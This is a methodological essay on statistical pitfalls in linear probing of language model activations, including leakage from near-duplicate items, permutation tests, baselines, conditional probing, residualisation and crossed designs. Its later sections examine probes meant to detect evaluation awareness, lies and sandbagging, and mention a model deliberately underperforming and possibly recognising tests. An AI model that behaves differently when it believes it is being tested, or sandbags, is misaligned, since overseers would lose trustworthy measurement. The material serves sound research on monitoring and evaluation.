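A grouped split helps only if it keeps all related items in the same group. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for biomedical data, found 21,435 pairs of near-duplicate samples in an analysis that held out whole studies, probably because some patients or samples appeared in more than one study. *bioLeak* therefore recommends a separate search for duplicates. Text datasets built from templates contain near-duplicates by design, since "Lyon is in France" and "Nice is in France" differ by one word.

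Suppose every item in a dataset has one near-identical twin, and a researcher uses five-fold cross-validation with a random split. About 80 per cent of test items will have their twin in the training data. If twins share a label, a probe that memorises its training data gets all of these items right and half of the others, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. If twins have opposite labels, it gets all of these items wrong and half of the others right, so its accuracy is 10 per cent.

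### When leakage pushes scores below chance

Opposite-labelled twins are common in probing, because researchers like to compare items that differ only in the property of interest. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, built pairs of correct and buggy solutions to programming problems, matched so that formatting would not reveal which was which. They then checked the match with a classifier that used only nine format features, such as the number of lines and comments. Its AUROC should have been 0.5, but was 0.398 under a random split. When they kept both solutions to a problem on the same side of the split, it was exactly 0.500.

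The nine features were identical within 341 of the 353 pairs of solutions. The classifier learned from one solution that a certain format meant "correct", then applied this to the buggy solution in the same pair. A linear model with nine features can't memorise hundreds of programs, so its score fell only to 0.398, not 0.1. The same method gave 0.360 on HumanEval, another set of programming problems.

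An earlier version of the dataset had the opposite problem. Weon and Kang had run the buggy solutions, but not the correct ones, through a program that standardised their layout. The format classifier used this difference to score 0.638. Errors like these can partly cancel each other out, so a format-only score near 0.5 is reassuring only if the split is sound.

The same thing can happen without exact pairs. Suppose ten statements in a dataset mention India, five of them true and five false, and a random split puts two of them in the test set. In four out of nine splits, the two test statements have the same label. The training data then have a surplus of the opposite label, so a probe that learns to associate India with that label gets both wrong. In the remaining splits, the training data are balanced and the word does not help. A probe relying only on this cue would average 28 per cent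 on these statements.

This probably explains some of the scores below 50 per cent from linear probes on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with scrambled weights. The probes classified 3,000 statements about cities, divided at random, and could overfit because they had 5,120 activations per statement. In a later run with different labels and 10,000 newly generated texts, probes on the scrambled network no longer scored far below 50 per cent.

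A score below chance can also reflect a real difference between the groups, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a direction for telling test prompts from ordinary ones gives an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers of Nemotron3-49B, when averaged over all tokens of the prompt. The paper set the accuracy threshold on mathematics and trivia benchmarks and then tested on an honesty benchmark, where the order of the two groups was reversed. The groups differ along this direction, but not consistently enough for it to be a general measure of evaluation awareness. Under a statistic that ignores the sign, the result would count as a success because it is 0.2 away from chance.

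### Refitting the probe after every shuffle

A binomial threshold is correct for a fixed classifier and independent test items. Cross-validation uses several classifiers with overlapping training data, so it is usually safer to use a permutation test, which estimates the chance distribution by shuffling the labels. Ojala and Garriga described such tests for classifiers in 2010. The classifier has to be retrained after each shuffle, because the score depends on the training items as well as the test items.

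Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured what happens without the retraining. Braun wanted to detect whether a language model had seen a benchmark during training, by probing for a difference between suspect items and reference items that the model could not have seen. The tests used simulated activations with no trace of memorisation, so every significant difference was a false alarm. A common shortcut, keeping the fitted probe and resampling only the items it scores, gave false alarms in 3.0 to 8.7 per cent of simulations, depending on the setting. Shuffles that refitted the probe gave them in 2.0 to 2.5 per cent. The target for both was 5 per cent. Braun ran only 40 to 60 simulations in most settings, so the gap amounts to a few false alarms. There is still a sound reason for it, since resampling with a fixed probe leaves out the variation that comes from training the probe.

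Refitting need not be slow. In ridge regression the predictions are a linear function of the labels, so the out-of-fold predictions can be written as

$$\hat{u} = \Pi \tilde{y}$$

where $\tilde{y}$ contains the labels and the matrix $\Pi$ depends only on the activations and the folds. A researcher computes $\Pi$ once, and each new shuffle then takes a single multiplication. For 1,000 items per set, Braun's program needs 6.5 seconds to build the matrix and 2.4 seconds for 2,000 shuffles. Refitting the probe from scratch each time would take nearly two hours.

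A permutation test can still give the wrong answer if it separates labels that depend on each other. In Weon and Kang's data, shuffling labels across all the solutions would break up the opposite-labelled pairs, so the shuffled scores would average about 0.5 and the real 0.398 could look significant. Swapping labels at random within each pair keeps them opposite. Because the features in most pairs are identical, the shuffled scores should then also be near 0.4, which is the true chance level for that dataset and split.

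### Matching the size of the baseline

A baseline classifier needs fair training conditions. Its score can change with the number of training items and the number of features, even when it has the same amount of information. Papers often leave out both numbers.

Braun found both effects while building a placebo baseline. Contamination should make suspect and reference items easier to separate at some depths of the network than at others. But differences in wording also become easier or harder to read from layer to layer. To measure this, Braun takes only reference items, none of which the model has seen, and divides them into two groups by a surface feature. Of several possible divisions, the procedure picks the one that a probe on the input embeddings can separate about as well as it separates the suspect items from the reference items. Probes on the other layers then show how a mere difference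 in wording changes with depth. The test statistic is

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell \left(A_\ell - A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}\right)$$

where $A_\ell$ is balanced accuracy at layer $\ell$ and the weights $w_\ell$ add up to zero, so an advantage that is the same at every layer cancels out. In one simulation, differences in wording became 50 per cent easier to read with depth. Without the placebo, the test gave false alarms 71.7 per cent of the time, and with it 5.0 per cent.

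Subtracting the placebo's scores works best when the placebo uses as many items as the real comparison. A probe trained on fewer items is less accurate, and the drop in accuracy varies between layers, so the subtraction can leave a pattern that looks like memorisation. With half as many items in the placebo, the false-alarm rate was 21.7 per cent (13 of 60 simulations), compared with 6.7 per cent (4 of 60) at equal size. In a second simulator, designed to resemble a transformer more closely, size made little difference. Braun requires equal sizes anyway, since this only means collecting twice as many reference items as suspect ones.

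The number of features had a larger effect. As Braun increased it from 96 to 1,200, a baseline classifier's accuracy fell from 65.2 to 57.0 per cent because it had more ways to overfit, although the two groups were equally separable in principle. The probe's apparent lead over this baseline therefore grew, and the false-alarm rate for the best layer's lead rose from 3.0 to 98.8 per cent. Sun and Kazakov's comparison has the opposite imbalance, with five position numbers in the baseline and 10,240 activations in the probe, so it may understate what the activations add.

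A placebo has its own sampling error. Braun tried the method on models whose developers had deliberately trained them on a random half of a benchmark's test items. One of four comparisons was significant, with $p = 0.0075$. When Braun repeated the placebo with eight different random splits, its value varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled scores did. Accounting for this extra variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. The result had already looked suspicious because it came from the model trained on the items 7 times, while the model trained on them 50 times showed nothing significant.

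### The spread of random directions

Random directions are a popular control for single-direction probes, but their AUROCs average 0.5 by symmetry, whatever the data. If half of all directions separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.9 and the other half with 0.1, the average would still be 0.5.

The spread depends on how different the classes are. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, $\Sigma$ the covariance within a class, and $d$ the number of dimensions. A random direction of length 1 captures $|\delta|^2/d$ of the squared difference on average, which is tiny. But it also captures only $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ of the variance within each class, where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total over all dimensions. In the ratio, $d$ cancels:

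$$d'^2 \approx \frac{|\delta|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}, \qquad \text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $d'$ is the distance between the classes along the direction, in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Having thousands of dimensions therefore does not alone prevent random directions from scoring above chance. For his evaluation prompts, Noël calculates a typical AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, ignoring the sign, and observes 0.599. He treats the formula as only a rough guide because it does not predict which models score higher.

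*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes the spread of its random directions as tight. With its 100 test prompts in each class, luck alone would give single directions a standard deviation of 0.041. Averaging several directions before calculating the spread would make it smaller, but it is not quite clear how many directions contribute to each point. The paper mentions one new direction per repeat, yet its formula for random seeds also numbers the directions within a repeat. The paper's main claim is that every model exceeds 0.7 at its best layer. The matching control would be the best layer for each random draw, which a plot of averages does not show.

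Taking the best layer creates a further difficulty, because the random directions at neighbouring layers should be as similar to each other as the real ones are. Noël tried a control that matched the similarity between adjacent layers. Its directions at more distant layers were still not similar enough, which gave it more independent chances at a high score. Six of seven models scored below this control, but only three scored below the one made by flipping the signs of the contrasts. Noël therefore relies mainly on the sign-flip control, which produces the lower baseline.

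Random directions are more useful in experiments that change a model's behaviour. Jalal-Kamali removed one direction from Llama's activations at every layer. Removing a direction and removing its reverse are the same operation, so opposite effects can't cancel. The model asked clarifying questions on 21 of 50 test prompts before any removal, on 9 after the direction that predicted those questions was removed, and on 19 after a random direction was removed.

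### How much of the excess this explains

Statistical effects are clearly too small to explain some of the elevated baselines. Luck cannot raise Hewitt and Liang's control score to 71 per cent on a test set with thousands of words, and they did not reach that score by choosing among layers.

The evaluation-awareness baselines are less clear-cut. Noël's test set has 400 prompts. If it is evenly split, the AUROC at one layer would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.029. Across 36 independent layers, the AUROC farthest from 0.5 in either direction would then be about 0.07 away on average. For the smallest and largest models on Noël's main scale, the sign-flipped directions were on average between 0.148 and 0.220 away from 0.5. Luck and selection could therefore account for at most about half of that distance, and probably less, because real layers are correlated. Most of the rest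 presumably comes from real differences between the two groups of prompts. A classifier that only counts words separates them with an AUROC of 0.993, since one group consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of ordinary user requests.

The baseline also depends on details that the original study did not record, such as which of the two prompt formats in the published code it used. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published distance from 0.5 is 0.211, while the sign-flipped directions average 0.148 under one format and 0.206 under the other. The model is therefore two standard deviations above its baseline under the first format and barely above it under the second.

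Even a correctly computed chance level may not be the most relevant baseline. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written the responses. This probe still predicted the large model's clarifying questions with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, because ambiguous prompts tend to lead to clarifying questions and the small model also represents that ambiguity. The large model's probe scores 37 points above chance but only about 14 points above the small model's probe.

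## Subtracting, conditioning and regressing out leftover structure

Subtraction is the simplest way to correct a score for a high baseline, and it gives the 14-point difference between Jalal-Kamali's two probes. Conditional probing gives the probe the baseline's features as well as the activations and counts only what the activations add. Residualisation removes from the activations whatever the surface features predict, then trains the probe on the rest. All three methods leave the dataset unchanged and try to correct for leftover structure by calculation. How well they work depends largely on how closely the surface features and the label coincide.

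### Scores do not add

Suppose a dataset has ten templates of equal size. In five of them 70 per cent of the items are positive, and in the other five 30 per cent. A classifier that recognises only the template has an AUROC of 0.70. A second classifier ignores the template and reads the content, well enough to rank a positive above a negative from the same template 72 per cent of the time. A third combines both kinds of evidence as well as possible. If the content scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, the results are:

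| What the classifier uses | AUROC | Information about the label, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Template only | 0.70 | 0.119 |
| Content only | 0.72 | 0.113 |
| Template and content | 0.80 | 0.215 |

Subtracting the template baseline from the combined score leaves 0.10, but within any one template the same classifier scores 0.22 above chance. The figures differ because the template alone ranks many pairs correctly. In 49 per cent of pairs, the positive item comes from a mostly positive template and the negative item from a mostly negative one, so the content cannot improve the ranking. Content helps mainly in the 42 per cent of pairs that the template leaves tied.

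The content-only classifier uses the content exactly as well as the combined one, but subtraction leaves it with a lower score, 0.02. The templates add nothing to its original score, yet the baseline subtracted from that score still includes their contribution.

Dividing by the largest possible gain, as Schlottmann's index does, doesn't fix this. The index is 33 per cent for the combined classifier and 44 per cent within a template. A researcher interested in content can compute the AUROC over pairs from the same template, as Sun and Kazakov did for pairs of calls to the same two tools. This requires both classes to occur in each template.

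Subtraction is safe when the baseline is close to chance, because there is little to correct. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared several published probes with classifiers trained only on the wording of the text. One truth probe, by Marks and Tegmark, was trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger and tested on statements about Spanish–English translations. It scored 0.97, while the wording classifier, trained and tested on the same two sets, scored 0.49. Wording learned from the number statements evidently doesn't help with translations, so nearly all of the probe's lead must come from the activations.

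The opposite case is Chen and colleagues' probes, which read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. The probes score between 0.94 and 0.98, but predictions from the wording alone score between 0.92 and 0.98. As a share of the gap between the wording-only score and a perfect score, the gender probe gains 27 per cent and the education probe loses 24 per cent. Garg warns that these percentages mostly reflect how small the gap is. Language models wrote the conversations by role-playing users with a given attribute, so the text was full of clues. The near-zero differences in score don't show that the chat model has no representation of its user, because a test on these conversations could hardly have detected one.

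### Conditioning on a stated baseline

Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, gives an example where subtraction gets the sign wrong. A probe on context-free word vectors tags the parts of speech in a sentence with 75 per cent accuracy. Its error is on "record", which occurs as both a noun and a verb but gets the same tag each time. A second, hypothetical representation stores a word's tag only when it differs from the word's usual tag, and is zero otherwise. A probe on this representation scores 25 per cent, so subtracting the baseline gives −50 points. But a probe that receives both inputs tags every word correctly, 25 points better than the word vectors alone, because the second representation holds exactly the information that depends on context.

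Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turn this into a procedure:

1. Choose the baseline features $B$, such as word identity, position or template.
2. Train a probe on $B$, with zeros in place of the activations so that the input has the same size.
3. Train a second probe of the same kind on $B$ together with the activations $R$.
4. Subtract the first probe's held-out score from the second's.

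The last step is still a subtraction, but the second probe no longer needs to find in the activations what the baseline already supplies. If the score is the log loss, the result estimates a quantity called conditional usable information. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family of probes a researcher is willing to use, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains for this family is

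$$U(B) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(Y \mid B)\right]$$

which is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach from $B$. The information that the activations add is the drop in this uncertainty when the probe receives them too:

$$U(B) - U(B, R)$$

The data-processing argument applies only if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. If $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted, a layer can add usable information by making the label easier to find.

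Usable information is also additive, unlike AUROC. In the ten-template example, the templates supply 0.119 bits and the content adds 0.096, for a total of 0.215. Subtracting the templates' 0.119 bits from the content-only classifier's 0.113 would give the content −0.006 bits, whereas conditional probing gives it 0.096. Pimentel and colleagues' gain could turn out negative for the same reason. They defined it as conditional information but, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, estimated it by training the two probes separately.

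Control tasks left open whether ELMo's first or second contextual layer carries more information about parts of speech. Conditioned on the context-free word layer, the first layer adds 0.22 bits about coarse part-of-speech tags and the second adds 0.20. Plain subtraction gives 0.20 and 0.16. Much of the first layer's lead therefore came from word identity, as Hewitt and Liang suspected, but the lead does not reverse as it did under selectivity. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer model, part-of-speech information beyond that in the word layer persists much deeper into the network than subtraction suggested. Conditioning did not change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

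### What conditioning cannot exclude

Conditional probing controls only for the features in $B$, and only in forms that the chosen probes can use. If a linear probe cannot make full use of a cue in the baseline, the activations may supply the same cue in a simpler form, and the method will count it as something the network added. Sun and Kazakov checked for this with a nonlinear classifier on their five position numbers. It scored 0.781, no better than the linear classifier's 0.792, so the activations' gain over position was not due to a weak baseline classifier.

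The choice of probe can also hide information that is present in the activations. Othello-GPT is a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. Garg built a baseline that records which player placed each disc and ignores all flips, then asked what a linear probe on the activations adds to it.

| How the label describes a square | Baseline | Baseline and activations |
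|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.768 | 0.767 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.808 | 0.989 |

The two labels describe the same board, but converting "mine" into "black" requires combining it with whose turn it is, which is a nonlinear operation. A linear probe can't do this, so its gain in the first row is zero. A nonlinear probe on the activations alone reaches 0.89 for black and white, compared with 0.80 for the best baseline classifier. The zero therefore reflects the limits of linear probes and is not evidence that the network fails to track flips.

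In theory the gain is never negative, because a probe can give an extra input no weight. With limited data, though, the gain can be negative. In Sun and Kazakov's study, a probe given both position and an untrained network's activations scored lower than one given position alone.

A probe's gain over a baseline can also differ between datasets because the available gain differs. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate. Each study came with a sampling variance, but the network had to infer how much the true effects differed between studies. A linear probe was then trained to predict the total precision of the evidence, which depends on both. Over a baseline that used only the sampling variances, the activations added 0.58 in $R^2$ on data like the training data and 0.31 on data where sampling error dominated. The same kind of probe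 applied to the full input added 0.62 and 0.33. The activations therefore held about 95 per cent of the available gain on both datasets, and their gain was smaller on the second because the data were less informative.

This check needs an estimate of how well anyone could predict the label from the full input. A simulation provides this estimate, but it is usually unavailable for natural text. In that case, Garg assumes that perfect prediction is possible, which can understate the network's share but not overstate it.

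### Regressing surface features out of the activations

Residualisation starts by predicting the activations themselves. For each item $i$, let $f_i$ be a list of surface features and $h_i$ the activation vector. A linear regression gives

$$h_i = a + C f_i + r_i$$

and the researcher trains the probe on the remainder $r_i$. The regression should use only the training folds. If it also uses the test items, the remainders for each group sum to zero over the whole dataset, so a surplus in the training data means a deficit in the test data. Scores can then fall below chance, much as they do with opposite-labelled twins.

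*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) is a good example of regressing out a confound. It uses a probe on a model's activations on a programming prompt to predict whether the code the model is about to write will pass its tests. The probe's AUROC is 0.881, and prompt length alone gives 0.657. After length is regressed out of every activation, the probe still scores 0.842. The regression removes only the linear part of length, but nonlinear classifiers given only prompt length also score well below 0.842, so any remaining trace of length could not produce that score by itself. Subtracting the length-only score from the original probe's score would have left 0.224, whereas the residualised probe scores 0.342 above chance.

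The method becomes riskier as the surface feature and the label overlap more. Take the two sources of equal size from the deception example, one with 80 per cent deceptive transcripts and the other with 20, and suppose that the network really does represent deception, by shifting its activations by an amount $\delta$. The average game transcript then contains a shift of $0.8\delta$, and regressing on the source subtracts it. A deceptive game transcript keeps only $0.2\delta$, and an honest one, which had no shift, ends up at $-0.8\delta$. Over both sources, the distance between the average deceptive item and the average honest one that is due to deception falls from $\delta$ to $0.64\delta$. If the deceptive shares are $p$ and $1-p$, the distance that remains is

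$$4p(1-p)\,\delta$$

Regressing out the source removes none of the difference between the classes at $p = 0.5$, about two thirds of it at $p = 0.9$, and all of it at $p = 1$, because the regression attributes to the source everything the source and the label share. Within each source, the two classes remain $\delta$ apart for any $p$ below 1, so a researcher can still find the difference by comparing items from the same source. At $p = 1$, each source contains only one class, so this comparison is impossible.

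*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that linear probes on Llama-2-7B predict the latitude and longitude of tens of thousands of places with an $R^2$ of 0.88. Country alone predicts latitude with an $R^2$ of 0.96. After Barenholtz regressed country out of the activations, the probe's $R^2$ fell to 0.01 or less. But a probe trained on the remainder still ordered places within their country, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe's correlations were only 0.35 and 0.23, presumably because it fitted mainly the differences between countries. Only 4 per cent of the variation in latitude lies within countries, so $R^2$ barely reflects this ability, and its fall to near zero doesn't show that the model represents nothing finer than country.

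Regression can also lower a probe's score simply by removing much of the variance in the activations, whatever that variance encodes. Barenholtz checked for this when regressing out what fixed word vectors predict, which lowered $R^2$ for Llama-2-7B from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same share of variance along random directions barely changed $R^2$, and neither did regressing out the word vectors' predictions after assigning the vectors to the wrong places. The drop was therefore due to what the regression removed rather than how much.

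### A perfect probe that falls to chance

When label and source coincide completely, the regression gives a dramatic result that is easy to misread. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, represents three kinds of reasoning differently. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks:

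- LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, which applies rules to premises
- ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, for induction, which generalises from examples
- αNLI for abduction, which looks for the best explanation of two observations

Each question was labelled with the kind of reasoning its benchmark is meant to test. A linear probe on the activations at the last prompt token reached 100 per cent accuracy at layer 32.

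Sahoo and colleagues then regressed three features out of the activations: the benchmark a question came from, its number of answer options, and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, with chance at 33.3 per cent. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because accuracy would have fallen to chance whether the network represented reasoning or only format. Every LogiQA question has the label "deductive", every ARC question "inductive" and every αNLI question "abductive", so benchmark and label divide the questions into the same three groups. Regressing out the benchmark subtracts almost exactly each group's average activation. All three classes then have the same average, and logistic regression cannot improve on a constant guess. Suppose the network had a unit that was 1 during deductive reasoning and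 0 otherwise, regardless of format. In this dataset the benchmark predicts that unit's value perfectly, so the regression would remove it too.

The experiment shows that this dataset cannot separate the two hypotheses, so the original score of 100 per cent is not evidence for distinct kinds of reasoning. This matters because many studies compare kinds of reasoning by taking each from a different benchmark. The experiment also doesn't support the claim in the paper's title that the probe detects format. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that including the benchmark in the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave a regression on only option count and response length to future work.

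Their other checks add little. A probe that predicts the benchmark also scores 100 per cent, but it is the same probe with its labels renamed. Accuracy stays nearly perfect when αNLI is left out so that all questions have four options. This rules out the number of options as the only cue, but the two remaining benchmarks still differ in vocabulary and subject.

The reported accuracy of 33.3 per cent for a classifier given only the number of options looks like a mistake. αNLI questions have two options and those in the other two benchmarks have four, so the classifier should identify all 250 αNLI questions. It should also get half of the other 500 right by always naming the same four-option benchmark. That would bring its accuracy to 66.7 per cent, which makes option count a much stronger cue than the paper reports.

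Sahoo and colleagues also looked for differences in behaviour. They compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each kind of reasoning, and the closest description matched the intended label 42.5 per cent of the time. They take this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. But if that figure covers all 750 answers, it is about five standard errors above chance, so by this measure the reasoning does vary a little between benchmarks. The measure is crude, because it relies on how similar two texts' activations are.

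Finally, they took the direction from one class average to another and added it to the model's activations while the model retried questions it had got wrong. The model then got 40.0 per cent of them right, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random directions. Five random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives $p = (5+1)/(20+1) = 0.286$. But the test used at most 15 questions, so one more correct answer would have changed the result by at least 6.7 points, and a test this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

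### Correcting scores instead of activations

Weon and Kang apply the same kind of regression to evaluation scores rather than activations, which makes the harm easier to measure. An evaluation score is a number that a judge, such as a reward model trained on human preferences, gives to each item. They predict the score from surface features, subtract the prediction, and check whether the remainder agrees better with the true labels.

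Their code audit gives residualisation ideal conditions. It uses the same 353 pairs of correct and buggy solutions as their format check, with a terse and a commented version of each. The table shows how much comments and correctness raised the reward.

| Effect on the reward | Original score | Residualised score |
|---|---|---|
| Adding comments to correct code | +0.083 | −0.041 |
| Adding comments to buggy code | +0.154 | +0.035 |
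| Correct rather than buggy, terse | +0.158 | +0.160 |
| Correct rather than buggy, commented | +0.087 | +0.084 |

The effect of comments fell by about 0.12 in both cases, and the remainder was not distinguishable from zero. The advantage of correct code changed by less than 0.01. The formula $4p(1-p)$ predicts this for $p = 0.5$, because comments are then equally common in correct and buggy code, so subtracting their effect does not reduce the effect of correctness.

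Even here, the correction worked only for the style of comment it was fitted on. Of three other styles, it overshot on one, reduced the effect on another and increased it on the third. Correcting for length alone was worse than not correcting at all. It raised the effect of adding documentation to correct code from 0.08 to 0.62, because the reward model scores some longer texts higher and others lower.

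In ordinary datasets, where surface features and labels are correlated, residualisation gave mostly bad results. On SQuAD, a reading dataset, the judge scored sentences by whether they answer a question. Weon and Kang selected the items that a classifier using only surface features gets wrong. Residualisation raised the judge's AUROC on these items from 0.706 to 0.882, but lowered its AUROC over all items from 0.932 to 0.836. AUROC over all items also fell in every other ordinary dataset where they found a gain on the selected items.

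The gain on the selected items is less impressive than it looks, because surface features are misleading on those items and subtracting anything correlated with those features will tend to help. In a simulation where the judge did not use the surface feature, residualisation raised the AUROC on the selected items from 0.903 to 0.987 but lowered the overall AUROC from 0.973 to 0.748. A researcher who reported only these difficult items would have presented a large overall loss as an improvement.

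It is also hard to tell reliably in advance whether an adjustment will do damage. Weon and Kang check beforehand that the surface features predict the label, that they predict the score, and that the judge does worse on the selected items. In their simulations, a harmful adjustment could pass all three checks. Residualisation raised agreement with the labels from 0.783 to 0.951 when the surface feature and the true property were uncorrelated, but lowered it from 0.933 to 0.737 when their correlation was 0.8. The checks can't rule out this harm because they rely only on what an auditor can observe, which isn't enough to determine how much of the surface feature belongs to the property itself.

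The sizes of these effects do not carry over to probes, because a judge's score is one number, while a probe can be retrained on thousands of residualised activations and may find the property elsewhere in them. Probes still have the same underlying problem, because regressing out surface features also removes any part of the property's signal that correlates with those features. If a probe's score falls after residualisation, the probe may have relied on format, or the regression may have removed part of what the probe was supposed to measure.

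Regressing out surface features linearly can also leave them recoverable by a nonlinear probe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), no linear probe could recover the removed features from a model's residualised scores in any of thirteen tasks, but a nonlinear probe could in seven. The traces were small, explaining between 2 and 11 per cent of the remaining variance. Weon and Kang found a much larger trace in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. When a nonlinear probe was used to recover the surface classifier's prediction, residualisation raised the probe's score from 0.581 to 0.827.

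There is a plausible explanation for this. The scores were probabilities, and a confident judge gives mostly values near 0 or 1. If the score is 1 and the surface features predict 0.7, the remainder is 0.3. If they predict 0.6, it is 0.4. Among items with a score near 1, the surface prediction can therefore be recovered almost exactly from the remainder, although the two are uncorrelated over all items. Activations with similarly extreme values could have the same problem, so a linear correction gives only a weak guarantee if the probe is nonlinear.

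Researchers can also apply the correction to a probe's output. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied directions meant to show whether a model's answer is correct. When asked, a model usually judges its correct answers to be correct, so such a direction might track either correctness or the model's judgement. Lu separated the two using answers where they disagree. Directions built only from correctness labels and tested on a different subject tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874.

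Lu also built one direction for correctness and one for self-judgement, and compared how well they transferred between mathematics and questions about films. The self-judgement direction did better in all eight comparisons. It still did better after a regression removed the effects of answer length and likelihood from the scores, so those two features do not account for the result. But the regression could not show what the original directions tracked, which required answers on which correctness and self-judgement disagree.

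## Breaking the link between format and label by design

Many datasets contain no items like Lu's, for which two explanations of a probe's score predict different outputs. If every test prompt is a multiple-choice question and every ordinary prompt is a chat message, a probe for tests and a probe for multiple choice give the same output on every item. To tell the two probes apart, someone has to write or collect tests that look like chat and ordinary requests that look like multiple choice.

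The main argument for redesigning the data instead of correcting the scores is that a correction can only reweight the items that already exist. Redesign also makes correction safer, because regressing out a format that is uncorrelated with the label removes none of the signal.

### What a crossed design removes

Let $c$ be $+1$ for a test prompt and $-1$ for an ordinary one, and let $f$ be $+1$ for benchmark format and $-1$ for chat. Suppose context shifts the average activation by $cu$ and format shifts it by $fv$, where the vectors $u$ and $v$ are at right angles. A researcher who has only benchmark-style tests and ordinary chats subtracts one average from the other and gets the direction $2(u+v)$. Up to a constant factor, this direction gives an item the score

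$$c\,|u|^2 + f\,|v|^2$$

On the training data, $c$ and $f$ always agree, so the probe looks perfect. On an ordinary request in benchmark format they disagree, and the probe classifies the request as a test whenever format shifts the activations more than context does. Failure on combinations absent from training therefore shows that format has the larger effect, but context may still have some effect. If the researcher instead trains on all four combinations of $c$ and $f$ in equal numbers, the format terms cancel and the direction is $2u$.

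Researchers can fill the four cells by writing pairs of items that differ in one respect, as Weon and Kang did for correct and buggy code. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* builds its probe from 16 such pairs, each presenting one task as a user's request and as a test, with similar style, length and topic. When writing pairs isn't possible, researchers can sample from a larger pool until both groups have the same spread of lengths. They can also have a language model rewrite items from one format into another. Sahoo and colleagues call for reasoning benchmarks that use the same layout, number of options and vocabulary for each kind of reasoning.

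### Holding out templates

An easier method is to keep the existing items and test the probe on templates that were not used in training. A cue that exists only in the training templates then doesn't raise the probe's score. Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed a strict version of this in *Test Harder than You Train* (2021). They tested probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations on harder items than those in training, ranking difficulty by criteria such as the distance between two related words. A probe that has only learned shallow shortcuts should do worse on such a split than on a random one.

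Test results depend on what the split holds out. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on honest answers and lies about 12 facts in one subject, such as geography, separated the two perfectly in other subjects. But the lies in every subject followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Holding out the kind of lie is a harder test. Researchers at Anthropic elicited lies in 12 settings and fine-tuned whole models to detect them, rather than training probes. The AUROC was 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but about 0.70 to 0.75 when they trained on half the kinds and tested on the rest.

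### Probes for evaluation awareness

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct separate test prompts from deployment prompts, the kind that real users send. To build their preferred probe, they asked the model whether it was being tested, gave it the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No", and filled in each answer in turn. The probe's direction is the average difference between activations on the two answers. They swapped the letters in half of the prompts, so the direction could not simply encode the letter.

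Nguyen and colleagues then used the probe to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what models know about themselves. The probe's AUROC was 0.816 at the best layer. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517, so they concluded that the probe had not simply exploited spurious correlations. These baselines were too weak to support that conclusion. Unlike the probe's training pairs, the prompts were not closely matched, and Noël's word-counting classifier reaches 0.993 on them.

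Some of the probe's errors also suggest that it detects format. It gave test-like scores to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems. It also classified as tests 100 per cent of prompts in an insider-trading dataset and 94 per cent in a sandbagging dataset (where a model deliberately underperforms). A probe that detects test-like formatting would give the same result, which Nguyen and colleagues took as a sign that safety evaluations look artificial to the model. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the same training pairs and scoring prompts to 15 models without controlling for format, and reported that awareness grows with model size.

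Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (March 2026) added the missing cells for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe is a logistic regression trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. The second probe is trained on all four cells. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classifies as "evaluation" at layer 24.

| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Trained on all four |
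|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Evaluation, casual | Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Deployment, casual | ShareGPT user messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT messages, rewritten | 94.5 | 7.2 |

To fill the last cell, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, sorted the user messages by question type. It then selected the messages that suited a benchmark and rewrote them as multiple-choice questions or structured maths and science problems. The standard probe classified nearly all of the rewritten messages as tests.

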